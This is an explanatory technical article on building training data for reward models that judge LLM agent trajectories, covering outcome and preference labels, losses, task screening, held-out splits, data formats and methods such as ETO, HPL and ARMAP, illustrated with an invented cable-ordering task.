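# Building training data for reward models that judge LLM agents

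## What a reward model for agents is trained on

A reward model for agents is a trained model that takes the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and returns a score for how well the attempt served the task. An agent is a large language model (LLM) plus the program that lets it act in a software environment, such as a web shop, a code repository or a text game. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, to clean training data and to train the agents themselves, especially on tasks that have no program to check the result.

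A reward model learns from labelled examples. To make these examples, developers choose tasks, run agents on them until they have both good and bad attempts, and label each attempt as good or bad. Published results conflict on whether varied examples make a reward model work on tasks and agents that its builders kept out of training.

### The agent loop and its record

An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a first observation and picks an action, such as a search. The environment, the software world the agent acts in, carries out the action and returns a new observation. The model then receives the whole history and picks the next action. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The scaffold is the program around the model that runs this loop and supplies prompts, tools and memory. Similar environments form a domain, such as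 web navigation, coding or household simulation. Many papers call the agent the policy.

One run of an agent on a task is a rollout, and it yields one trajectory: the instruction, then each action and the observation that followed. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, the trajectory is simply the full array of messages at the end of the run. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, convert trajectories from seven public datasets into one format, with the available tools listed at the top and every tool call stored as a small structured object that holds a name and arguments. An invented shopping task, stored in roughly that way, looks like this:

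| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Tools | `search`, `open_item`, `choose_option`, `add_to_cart`, `checkout` |
| Instruction | Order one black USB-C cable, at least 2 metres long, for under 15 dollars. |
| Action 1 | `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "black usb-c cable 2 m"}}` |
| Observation 1 | A17: cable, 2 m, 12.99. B04: cable, 1 m, 8.99. |
| Action 2 | `{"name": "open_item", "arguments": {"id": "A17"}}` |
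| Observation 2 | A17, 2 m, 12.99. Colours: white (default), black. |
| Action 3 | `{"name": "add_to_cart", "arguments": {"id": "A17", "quantity": 1}}` |
| Observation 3 | In cart: A17, white, 2 m, 12.99. |
| Action 4 | `{"name": "checkout", "arguments": {}}` |
| Observation 4 | Order 5531 placed: A17, white, 2 m, 12.99. |
| Final message | Your black 2-metre cable is on its way, for 12.99 dollars. |

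This attempt failed because the agent never chose a colour, so the shop is sending a white cable. The rest of the record looks like a success, which makes the attempt a hard negative, a bad trajectory that closely resembles a good one.

### Three kinds of label and their losses

Suppose a developer runs the agent on the cable task eight times. The runs differ because language models sample their output, and the agent orders the right cable in three of them.

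An outcome label grades a whole trajectory, so eight rollouts get eight labels. The label can be pass/fail or a degree of completion (a white cable of the right length might earn partial credit). For the cable task, the labels could come from an executable check, a program that inspects the final state, here by looking up the order in the shop's database. Where nobody can write such a program, developers often use a model judge, a language model prompted, but not trained, to grade trajectories.

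The usual loss for pass-or-fail labels, meaning the number that training pushes down, is cross-entropy. The reward model outputs a probability p that the trajectory passes, and the label y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the model gives the white-cable trajectory p = 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the order had been correct, the same output would have given a loss of 0.22. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's ordinary next-word training to build a reward model for software-repair agents. The model receives a trajectory and answers yes or no, and training adjusts the probability of that single word. The score is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. The labels come from running each repair task's tests.

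A preference pair consists of two trajectories for the same task, with the better one marked. Pairing each of the three passing rollouts with each of the five failing ones gives 15 pairs, but these add no information beyond the eight outcome labels they are derived from. If all eight rollouts fail, the task has eight outcome labels but yields no pairs. Pairs are more useful when a person or a judge can tell which of two attempts is better but would struggle to score either one.

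To learn from pairs, the reward model gives every trajectory an unbounded score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, then turns two scores into a probability that the better trajectory wins. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, use it to train reward models for tool calls:

P(better beats worse) = exp(r_better) / (exp(r_better) + exp(r_worse))

loss = −ln P

If the reward model gives a correct cable order a score of 2.0 and the white-cable order 1.0, the gap is 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_better) shows that the probability that the correct order is better is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, which gives a loss of 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores would raise the loss to 1.31. At a gap of 3, the loss is only 0.05, so the pair contributes little to further training.

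The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score on the cable task changes nothing. A score of 2.0 on that task and a score of 2.0 on a flight booking may therefore not mean the same chance of success. Agarwal and colleagues add a small term to keep scores centred on zero, which stops the scale from drifting but does not turn a score into a probability of success.

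A step value estimates the average final reward the agent will collect from a given point in a trajectory. Suppose five of the eight rollouts make the same search and open item A17. Three of those choose black and pass, while the other two put the white cable in the cart and fail. The estimated value is then 3/8 = 0.375 at the start, 3/5 = 0.6 on the product page, and 0 once the white cable is in the cart. The estimate of 0 is based on only two rollouts, and another run might well notice the colour and fix it. Decent step values therefore require many rollouts from many points, which takes a lot of compute. The loss is squared error, (predicted value − estimated value)², so a prediction of 0.4 on the product page gives a loss of 0.04. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains on values of this sort, obtained by tree search.

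The main ideas are older than LLM agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model and trained the program on that function, using feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used outcome labels instead. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. When the verifier chose among 100 new solutions to each problem, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter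 model. They trained the verifier with squared error on these pass-or-fail labels and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference, so the choice of loss depends less on the type of label than textbooks suggest. They also noted that solutions with flawed reasoning still count as correct if they reach the right answer. Outcome labels for agents have the same problem.

The choice between single labels and pairs may matter more than the exact loss. Li and colleagues first trained on individual responses with scores between 0 and 1, but switched to pairs after finding that the model learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training set. That experiment was preliminary and used graded scores, whereas Shum and colleagues got good results from pass-or-fail labels on whole trajectories, so it is weak evidence against single labels in general.

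### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N, the developer samples N trajectories and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Picking at random from the eight cable rollouts succeeds 37.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would always pick a successful rollout, but it couldn't help on a task where all eight fail. Shum and colleagues ran the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max 32 times on each of the 500 software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Choosing by score raised the share of issues solved from 67.0% to 74.6%.

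Drawing more samples does not always improve accuracy. In the mathematics experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Best-of-N also assumes that the developer can discard the attempts that are not selected. That works for code patches in a sandbox, but it is a problem when eight attempts place eight real orders in a shop.

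Developers can use the same scores to filter training data. They collect unlabeled trajectories, keep the ones that score well and fine-tune an agent on them. Agarwal and colleagues report that this produces better fine-tuned models from significantly less data.

The most demanding use is reinforcement learning, in which training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An executable check can supply the reward where one exists, and a reward model can stand in where none does. The best comparison of the two comes from coding, where checks are available. Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent with three kinds of reward and measured how many SWE-bench Verified issues it solved on a single attempt. The agent solved 51.8% when trained on test results alone and 54.8% when the reward model's score was added. Training on the score alone gave faster progress early on but weaker results later,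 although on four other benchmarks it did about as well as training on tests alone. The reward model was therefore a useful addition to the tests and a tolerable replacement for them. However, it had learned from test results on software tasks, and a domain with no checks would be harder.

### Pairwise accuracy and AUROC

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the better trajectory the higher score. If it orders 12 of the 15 cable pairs correctly, its pairwise accuracy is 80%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

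Within one task, with no ties, pairwise accuracy and AUROC are equal. They can differ when AUROC pools several tasks. Suppose that on an easy task a success scores 0.9 and a failure 0.7, and on a hard task a success scores 0.5 and a failure 0.3. Both same-task pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the hard task's success scores below the easy task's failure, so only three of the four possible success-failure comparisons are right and AUROC is 0.75. This misordering would affect filtering with one cut-off for all tasks, but not best-of-N, which never compares across tasks.

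Best-of-N results depend only on which trajectory the reward model ranks first, so they can also hide errors further down the ranking. Shum and colleagues built two reward models that improved best-of-N results almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but whose AUROC differed by 0.095. In reinforcement learning, performance improved steadily with the higher-AUROC model and collapsed with the other. The higher-AUROC model was also about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores matched actual success rates more closely, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from its better ranking.

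### Why chat preferences are a poor substitute

Reward models for chatbots learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Plenty of these pairs already exist, but pairs of bare replies can't teach a model to compare an agent's final message with its tool outputs, because they contain no tool outputs. The cable trajectory shows why that comparison matters. Judged as a reply, its final message is nearly ideal: short, polite and responsive to the request. A judge can find the fault only by comparing the message with observations 3 and 4.

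Success depends on the state of the environment, not on the text of the record. For a flight-booking agent, Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the environment's database, whatever the agent announces at the end. The cable record happens to contain the line that reveals the outcome, but a web page may display a confirmation for an order that never went through. A person or model labeling from the text alone would then give the reward model a failure labeled as a success.

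Trajectories can also be too long to fit in a reward model's input. Shum and colleagues found that 12.5% of their software trajectories fit within 32,000 tokens (word fragments), an input limit typical of earlier reward models for software agents. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, 99.5% fit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested reward models and prompted judges on single tool calls. Their benchmark has 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call, and many of the errors are small, such as a player count of 5 where the request called for 6. Most reward models built for natural-language replies did poorly, while every large model prompted as a judge scored above 80%. Their own reward model, trained on 180,000 tool-call examples, did best. Some of its lead may come from the training set and the benchmark being built the same way, since the incorrect calls in both are language model outputs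 that differed from a reference answer. General-purpose reward models came closer to prompted judges on whole trajectories. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that these reward models picked the better of two trajectories in 53% to 69% of cases, compared with 70% for the best prompted judge.

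## Choosing tasks and setting some aside for testing

A task is worth including if its instruction is clear, the developer can reset its environment, there is evidence of whether the agent succeeded, and agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The cable order meets all four conditions. Its instruction names a colour, a length and a price, so two careful people would agree on which orders satisfy it, as they would not with "Order a decent cable". The order in the shop's database shows whether the agent succeeded, and the eight rollouts included both passes and failures.

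The environment has to be reset between runs, which is easy to overlook. If the agent buys the last black cable in stock on the first run, it will fail the other seven through no fault of its own, and the reward model will learn something false from those labels. A reset also wipes the order database, so the checker has to run before the reset.

### Where tasks come from

Existing benchmarks are the quickest source of tasks because they come with environments and checkers, and often with finished runs. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 21,000 labelled trajectories from public sources for just three benchmarks. But the benchmarks are small. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues, Toolathlon has 108 tool-use tasks, and TerminalBench has 89 command-line tasks. A developer who trains on a benchmark also can't use it as a clean test afterward.

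Tool collections offer more variety. Many services publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software, so one agent can use hundreds of services without custom code for each. However, runs that use real services can be harder to label. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven earlier methods of generating agent tasks and lists no executable outcome checks for the three that use real services or websites. Without such checks, the developer needs a person or a model judge to label each run. A live service may also change between rollouts.

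Code repositories supply both tasks and a way to check the results, since a developer can restore an old version of the code, let the agent attempt a fix and run the tests. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) brings together several datasets, including SWE-Gym, which covers real GitHub tasks, and SWE-smith, which covers synthetic bugs. Repositories are probably the best source of tasks for coding agents, but they don't provide shopping or travel tasks.

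Synthesized tasks can cover any domain that a program can imitate. The generator builds the environment, the task and the check together, so the developer controls the difficulty and can reset everything. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic services may lack the changing interfaces, noisy responses and complicated business rules of real ones. The generator can also make the same mistake about a task in both the instruction and the check.

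### How CrossEnv builds a task

CrossEnv generates tasks that span several environments. In one example, an agent books a flight and a hotel, then reserves a restaurant that fits the arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveller's preferences. The agent can't choose the restaurant without information from the other services. Joining separately built environments is hard because their data may disagree. For example, the same hotel might have one address in the booking service and another in the map service.

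The pipeline has five stages:

1. **Research.** The pipeline starts from 801 MCP services and 682 public skill documents, which describe procedures for agents to follow. One agent gathers documentation and another builds an initial database for each environment.
2. **Graphs.** Each environment gets a graph whose nodes are types of things, such as people, cities and hotels. The arrows are relations that tools support: `search_hotels` links a city to a hotel, and `reserve_room` links a person to a hotel.
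3. **Composition.** The pipeline joins the graphs wherever they share a type. It then samples a connected piece that covers at least two environments, checks that the operations make sense together and sets an objective.
4. **Tools.** A coding agent writes any missing tools. Tests cover their outputs, their changes to the data and their handling of errors.
5. **Data and verification.** The pipeline picks specific records, resolves conflicts between databases and leaves out anything the agent is supposed to create. It runs a reference solution, and once that works it generates the instruction and the verification rules.

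The rules check tool outputs, the final state of each database and whether the databases agree with each other. A run passes only if it satisfies every rule. The pipeline tests that the rules reject bad outcomes, such as a skipped operation or a wrong value. It then resets the environments, replays the reference solution and runs an agent five times from the same starting state. A task stays in the dataset if the replay passes and at least two of the five attempts succeed.

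Yu and colleagues obtained 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, using about 4,000 tokens per task on average. That figure includes building the environments but not filling in the data or validating the tasks. They also sampled 100 finished tasks and found that every reference solution passed, which was expected because tasks were included only if their solutions replayed successfully. More informative checks on subsets of the sample found that skipping a required operation prevented full credit, while harmless changes to the order of queries did not.

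It is harder to know whether the rules would accept a valid solution very different from the reference run, because the expected outcomes come from that run alone. The two successful agent attempts are somewhat reassuring. Yu and colleagues used the tasks to train agents rather than reward models, so their results don't show how good a reward model trained on such tasks would be.

### Screening for tasks with mixed outcomes

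CrossEnv's filter removes tasks that agents can't solve, but it keeps tasks that they always solve. A reward model also needs failed attempts. If all attempts at a task end the same way, they yield no pairs of a success and a failure, and their outcome labels can teach the model to predict the result from the instruction alone.

The usual remedy is to run an agent n times on each task and keep the tasks that produce at least one pass and one failure. Let p be the agent's pass rate on a task, and assume that the rollouts are independent. The chance that all n pass is pⁿ, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other result is mixed, so:

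P(both outcomes) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten rollouts and a pass rate of 0.1, the probability of at least one pass and at least one failure is 1 − 0.1¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The table compares this screen with CrossEnv's rule of two passes in five attempts, assuming the reference replay succeeds.

| Pass rate | Chance of surviving a ten-rollout mixed screen | Chance of surviving CrossEnv's rule |
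|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 18% | over 99.9% |

The mixed screen treats hard and easy tasks alike and removes most of those at either extreme, including some that would be useful for training. At a pass rate of 0.02, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success. Best-of-N could help a great deal on such tasks, but only if the reward model can pick out one good trajectory among dozens of bad ones, and the screen removes most of the tasks that would train it to do this. The screen also loses rare failures on easy tasks, and these failures are often close to successful runs.

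Running more rollouts recovers some of these tasks but takes more compute. For a 90% chance of seeing both a pass and a failure, a developer needs 22 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.1 and 114 at 0.02. Stopping as soon as both outcomes have appeared saves compute on tasks with middling pass rates, which need only three rollouts on average at a pass rate of 0.5.

A task can pass the screen with one success in ten rollouts, but a single good trajectory may be too few for training the reward model. The task's true pass rate could also be well below 10%, and fresh rollouts give a fairer estimate of it.

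Which tasks pass the screen also depends on the agent. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) used ten rollouts of one agent to screen 400 function-calling tasks and kept 200. It later counted 143 of those 200 as mixed for an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 56 for one running GPT-5-mini. A developer who collects data from several agents should therefore screen with several agents, and repeat the screen when a much stronger one becomes available. It also makes sense to keep a sample of the rejected tasks for testing, because the finished reward model will have to judge tasks of every difficulty.

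### What to hold out

A test set can differ from the training set in several ways, and how to interpret a good score depends on the difference. In the table below, a "repository or site" is one codebase or website that the agent reaches through familiar tools, while a "new environment" has new tools.

| Kept out of training | What a good score shows | Example of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | The model can judge new attempts at familiar tasks | Training includes a run up to step 20, and the test includes the same run up to step 21, with the same label |
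| Task | The model can judge new tasks in familiar software | The test contains the cable order again, with "2 metres" changed to "200 cm" |
| Repository or site | The model can judge work on an unfamiliar codebase or website | A random split of SWE-bench Verified puts issues from the same 12 repositories on both sides |
| Environment | The model can judge the use of unfamiliar tools | A "new" test environment combines two services that training covered separately |
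| Domain | The model can judge a different kind of work | The developer holds out travel, but the same calendar tools appear in training under office work |
| Agent | The model can judge the behaviour of an unfamiliar agent | The test agent's language model appears in training with a different scaffold |

When training and test issues come from the same repository, leakage is easy to miss because the issues themselves are different. SWE-bench Verified has about 42 issues per repository on average, so a reward model can learn that fixes to one project usually fail and apply that to the project's test issues. Websites raise the same problem. Song and colleagues' training collection includes 4,200 runs that explored the sites of WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites that they also use for testing. Fine-tuning on data from the collection raised one agent's success rate on WebArena from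 4.5% to 21.0%. The gain on the benchmark's tasks is real, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent would perform on websites it has never visited.

Yu and colleagues tested how agents cope with new combinations of environments. Half of their 300 test tasks used pairs of environments that had appeared together in training, and the other half used pairs of familiar environments that had not. Training raised the success rate of their largest agent by 28 percentage points on the familiar pairs and 16 points on the new ones, so the skill carried over in part. Yu and colleagues say the result does not show that agents would succeed in entirely new services.

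Splitting tasks by domain requires checking the tools as well as the domain labels, because different domains can share tools. CrossEnv sorts its environments into 10 business domains and 84 capability categories, and many categories belong to more than one domain. Calendar and scheduling tools, for example, fall under travel, office work and life services.

The safest procedure is to choose the highest level at which the reward model must generalize and assign whole units at that level to the test set before generating any data. If the goal is to judge work on new codebases, the developer sets aside entire repositories before making rollouts, partial trajectories and pairs. Randomly splitting the finished pairs would put the same trajectory in both the training and test sets.

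### EarlyEval's held-out agents

Agents need to be considered separately from tasks because a test can use a new agent on old tasks or an old agent on new tasks. EarlyEval is a detailed example of the first case. It predicts whether an unfinished run will pass, so that developers can stop the run early and save money. It uses small decision-tree models rather than a language model, but its purpose is similar to a reward model's.

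EarlyEval uses one predictor to detect signs of success and another to detect signs of failure. Their inputs include counts of edits and errors, the text of actions and observations, and overlap with the reference solution if the benchmark provides one. When either predictor's confidence passes a threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted outcome.

Shi and colleagues held out one agent at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. On SWE-bench Verified, all 16 agents used the same scaffold, so the held-out agent differed from the others only in its language model. At a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval stopped 34.8% of runs early and was right on 95.0% of those.

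The 37 agents on TerminalBench combined various models and scaffolds, so leaving out one agent was not enough. With OpenHands running Claude Opus 4.5 as the test agent, the training data could still include OpenHands with another model and Claude Opus 4.5 in another scaffold. Shi and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests. One excluded every trajectory that used the test agent's model, and the other excluded every trajectory that used its scaffold. At a threshold of 0.85, the results were:

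| TerminalBench result | Same model excluded | Same scaffold excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted successes that were correct | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Predicted failures that were correct | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Runs stopped as successes | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Runs stopped as failures | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| Agent steps saved | 35.4% | 17.7% |

An unfamiliar scaffold was harder for EarlyEval than an unfamiliar model in most respects. Its predictions of success became much less reliable, and the savings halved. Its predictions of failure stayed accurate, but it made fewer than half as many of them. Shi and colleagues say this is because the scaffold sets the rhythm of a run, including when the agent edits, tests and receives feedback, and their features depend heavily on that rhythm. A reward model that reads the full text might depend on it less.

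The exact gap is only a rough guide. At a threshold of 0.90, it shrinks to 82.7% against 77.0% for predicted successes, though EarlyEval then stops fewer than 3% of runs as successes in either test. The two exclusions may also remove different amounts of training data. Shi and colleagues give no TerminalBench score for the ordinary test that leaves out only the agent, so their results don't show how much either stricter test lowered the score.

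Every task in the test set had also appeared in training, with other agents' attempts. That suits EarlyEval, whose purpose is to rerun known benchmarks cheaply, but it leaves open how much the predictors' accuracy depends on having seen the tasks in training. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy stayed at 94.5% without the task description and 93.9% without the reference-solution features, which include the repository's name. Shi and colleagues report no result with both removed.

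A reward model for general use needs to be tested on new tasks attempted by new agents. Holding out the same tasks for every agent, as Gill and colleagues do, makes this easy. The developer can then compare scores for all four combinations of old or new tasks with old or new agents, and see which change lowers the score.

### Converting the records to one format

Trajectories from different sources usually differ in format. One web dataset may store raw HTML and another an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page. One coding agent may issue shell commands while another calls named editing tools. If most passing trajectories come from one dataset and most failing ones from another, a reward model can learn to distinguish the datasets instead of the outcomes.

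Song and colleagues' Agent Data Protocol is a useful format to start from. Each trajectory has an `id`, a `content` list of alternating actions and observations, and a `details` field for other information. An action can be a tool call, a piece of code or a message. An observation can be text, marked as coming from the user or the environment, or a web page with its address, contents and an optional screenshot. The first two steps of the cable run would look roughly like this:

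| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Action 1 | `APIAction(function="search", kwargs={"query": "black usb-c cable 2 m"})` |
| Observation 1 | `TextObservation(source="environment", content="A17: cable, 2 m, 12.99. B04: cable, 1 m, 8.99.")` |

Conversion takes two steps, followed by automatic checks. One script per dataset turns the raw records into a common format, and one script per agent turns that format into training text for the agent. With D datasets and A agents, direct conversion needs D × A scripts, while the common format needs D + A. Song and colleagues wrote 4,892 lines of code to convert 13 datasets and an average of 77 lines for each of three agents. They estimate that supporting 100 agents would take about 12,600 lines with the common format, compared with 489,200 for direct conversion.

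A team that trains one reward model with one input format won't save work this way, because 13 datasets need 13 scripts with or without the shared format. The shared format saves work when the team changes what the reward model reads, for instance by shortening long web pages, because the team then edits one script instead of 13.

Datasets in a common format can still differ in content. Song and colleagues found written reasoning alongside every tool call in some datasets, 42% of tool calls in SWE-Gym, and none in Mind2Web, a dataset of human web demonstrations. A reward model could use the presence of reasoning to infer which dataset a trajectory came from, so the developer may need to remove the reasoning everywhere or balance it across passes and failures. About 83% of the full collection's 1.3 million trajectories come from one synthetic dataset whose records average 1.3 rounds of interaction.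 Such short records are of little use for judging long tasks, so the collection's total size can be misleading.

The protocol was designed for training agents to imitate trajectories, and its description includes no field for the outcome, so a reward-model developer has to add one. The trace format in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) is a useful example because it requires a task ID, rewards and costs as well as the events. Each record also needs its repository or site, environment, domain, language model and scaffold so that the developer can make the splits described above. Adding these at collection time is much easier than reconstructing them later.

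These extra fields should stay out of the text that the reward model reads. The scheme in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) is probably enough for that text. It keeps the steps in order and records each step's role, such as user or tool, and content. If the input also named the agent, the reward model could learn which agents usually pass and score a trajectory by which agent produced it.

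## Producing good and bad trajectories

For each task, developers need at least one good attempt and one bad one. They can get these by sampling many attempts, comparing an expert's attempts with a learner's, writing the instruction after the run, or branching attempts from a shared history.

Most of the published evidence comes from teams that used the trajectories to train agents rather than reward models, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their results are only an indirect guide to building reward model data, because copying an expert's style does an agent little harm, while a reward model that has learned to reward that style will misjudge other agents.

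### Sampling the same task many times

The simplest method is to run agents on a task repeatedly and sort the results with the checker. Two settings control how much one agent's attempts differ. Temperature makes the choice of words more or less random, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely words. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) varied both to collect three to ten attempts per task from one model. Changing the prompt, the model or the scaffold adds more variety. At a temperature near zero, the attempts are almost identical, while at a very high temperature, many failures are just malformed tool calls.

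These failures are real behaviour, so nobody has to invent them. However, the rarer outcome can take many runs to find. An agent that passes 95% of the time fails once in 20 attempts on average.

Ye and colleagues found that more attempts per task did not always improve their trained agent's performance. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the agent's average reward (out of 100) was 57.6 with five attempts per task, 58.2 with six and 54.9 with seven. Such a sharp drop from one extra attempt could be noise, but performance on two other benchmarks also fell as the number of attempts neared the top of the range.

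The typical problem with pooling trajectories from several agents is that a reward model can predict the label by recognising the agent. This can happen when a strong agent supplies most of the successes and a weak one most of the failures. Comparing only attempts by the same agent avoids the problem but yields fewer pairs.

### Expert demonstrations against a learner's failures

An expert can supply successes on tasks that the learner never solves. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), the origin of much later work of this kind. It has four steps:

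1. Fine-tune a model on expert trajectories so that it can attempt the tasks competently.
2. Have this learner attempt each training task once.
3. Compare its reward with the expert's. If the rewards differ, keep the pair and prefer the trajectory with the higher reward. If both attempts succeed, discard the pair.
4. Train the learner on the pairs with DPO, and repeat from step 2 if desired.

Once the expert trajectories exist, this requires only one learner attempt per task. ETO raised the average reward of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of ScienceWorld tasks. Further rounds soon stopped helping. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent performed worse after a second round than before it had trained on any pairs. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the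 same tasks and expert trajectories.

ETO was also tested without an expert on WebShop, by training an untuned model only on pairs of its own attempts. This lowered the model's average reward from 17.9 to 12.5. WebShop gives partial credit, so the preferred attempt in a pair may be only slightly less bad than the other. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts instead raised the reward to 48.4, and training on pairs after that raised it to 51.2.

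ETO also treats the learner as wrong from its first action, even if the mistake came late. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which adds two shorter contrasts. The expert is GPT-4o, and the learner is a smaller model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's successful runs.

| Contrast | Preferred side | Rejected side | On the cable task |
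|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | The expert's run | The learner's run, if it earns a lower reward | The black-cable order against the white-cable order |
| Continuation | The rest of the expert's run from some step | The learner's run from the same step to the end | After opening A17: choose black, add to cart, check out, against add to cart, check out |
| Action group | A stretch of the expert's run | The same number of learner actions from the same point | Choose black, add to cart, against add to cart, check out |

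In the last contrast, the number of actions doesn't indicate which side is better. To score an action group, Gao and colleagues run the learner five times from the point where the group ends and average the final rewards. They treat a comparison as hard when the two groups' scores are close. But with only five rollouts, some small gaps are due to chance. On a pass-or-fail task, two groups that both have a true value of 0.5 would receive different scores about 75% of the time.

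The shorter contrasts are also expensive. The following figures are for a learner with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, where IPR is an earlier method that uses continuations:

| Data | Model calls | Generation time | Success on unseen ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories (ETO) | about 30,000 | 1 h 7 min | 66.4% |
| Continuations (IPR) | about 750,000 | 6 h 13 min | 66.7% |
| Action groups (HPL, four ways of dividing a run) | 194,000 to 221,000 | 3 h 21 min to 4 h 15 min | 64.2% to 74.4% |

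HPL also trains on the other two kinds of pair, so the full recipe needs roughly a million calls. Two of its four variants gained about 8 percentage points over ETO on the unseen tasks, and the other two did no better. With a larger learner, all four beat ETO, though two by only about a point. Continuations alone required 25 times as many calls as ETO's data and produced almost no gain.

GPT-4o wrote the preferred side of every pair and the learner wrote the rejected side. This is the serious flaw for training a reward model, which could get every pair right just by recognising GPT-4o's writing. ETO's pairs have nearly the same problem, since the expert usually earns the higher reward. Fine-tuning the learner on the expert's runs makes the two write more alike, but probably not enough to hide which of them wrote a given run.

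### Writing the instruction after the run

A failed attempt at one task may be a perfect attempt at another. If the agent orders a white cable when the instruction asked for a black one, the developer can change the instruction to ask for white. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, build a whole dataset in this way:

1. A language model looks at the environment and proposes an instruction.
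2. An agent tries to carry it out.
3. A language model reads the trajectory and rewrites the instruction to match what the agent did. This gives the good trajectory.
4. A language model alters some of the actions so that the result no longer satisfies the instruction. This gives the bad one.

The method needs no expert, human labels or executable check. Chen and colleagues mostly used Llama 3 70B, an open model, to generate the data. They then trained a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model for each environment and used it to choose among attempts by a Llama 70B agent, up to 10 per task on WebShop and ScienceWorld and up to 100 on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle:

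| Environment | Pairs | Tokens per pair | Score without the reward model | Score with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 2,436 | 2,728 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | 4,064 | 625 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Game of 24 | 37,885 | 339 | 6.0 | 19.0 |

The data costs little to produce, and the gains on WebShop and Game of 24 are large. The ScienceWorld gain is small and depends on having enough pairs. With a fifth of the pairs, best-of-ten scored 50.0 on the unseen tasks, which is worse than a single attempt at the agent's default settings. Chen and colleagues' claim that their method performs well with little data holds for a smaller Llama 8B agent but not for this one.

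This method's characteristic weakness is that it relies on a language model to describe the run correctly and then turn it into a useful bad trajectory. If the rewritten instruction mentions something the agent didn't do, a failed run is labeled a success. The bad trajectories also vary widely in usefulness. In one published WebShop pair, the task asks for 6-watt speakers and the bad trajectory buys 20-watt ones, which makes it a good hard negative. In a published ScienceWorld pair, the bad trajectory connects a painting to the kitchen, which the environment allows, and then tries to connect the agent to a bathtub, which the environment rejects as an unknown action, so a reward model can reject the trajectory without using the task description.

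Chen and colleagues found that their reward models' most common mistake was overlooking one of several conditions in the instruction, such as a requirement for fluoride that could be checked only in the product description. They propose adding training examples with more complex and detailed conditions. They did not test whether easy negatives had caused the mistakes, but such negatives would do little to prevent them.

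### Branching from a shared history

If two attempts are identical up to a certain action and only one succeeds, the cause must lie at or after that action. In the cable task, five of the eight rollouts are identical up to the product page, where the agent chooses black in three and does not in the other two. Comparing these branches focuses the reward model on the choice of colour rather than on differences in how the agents searched.

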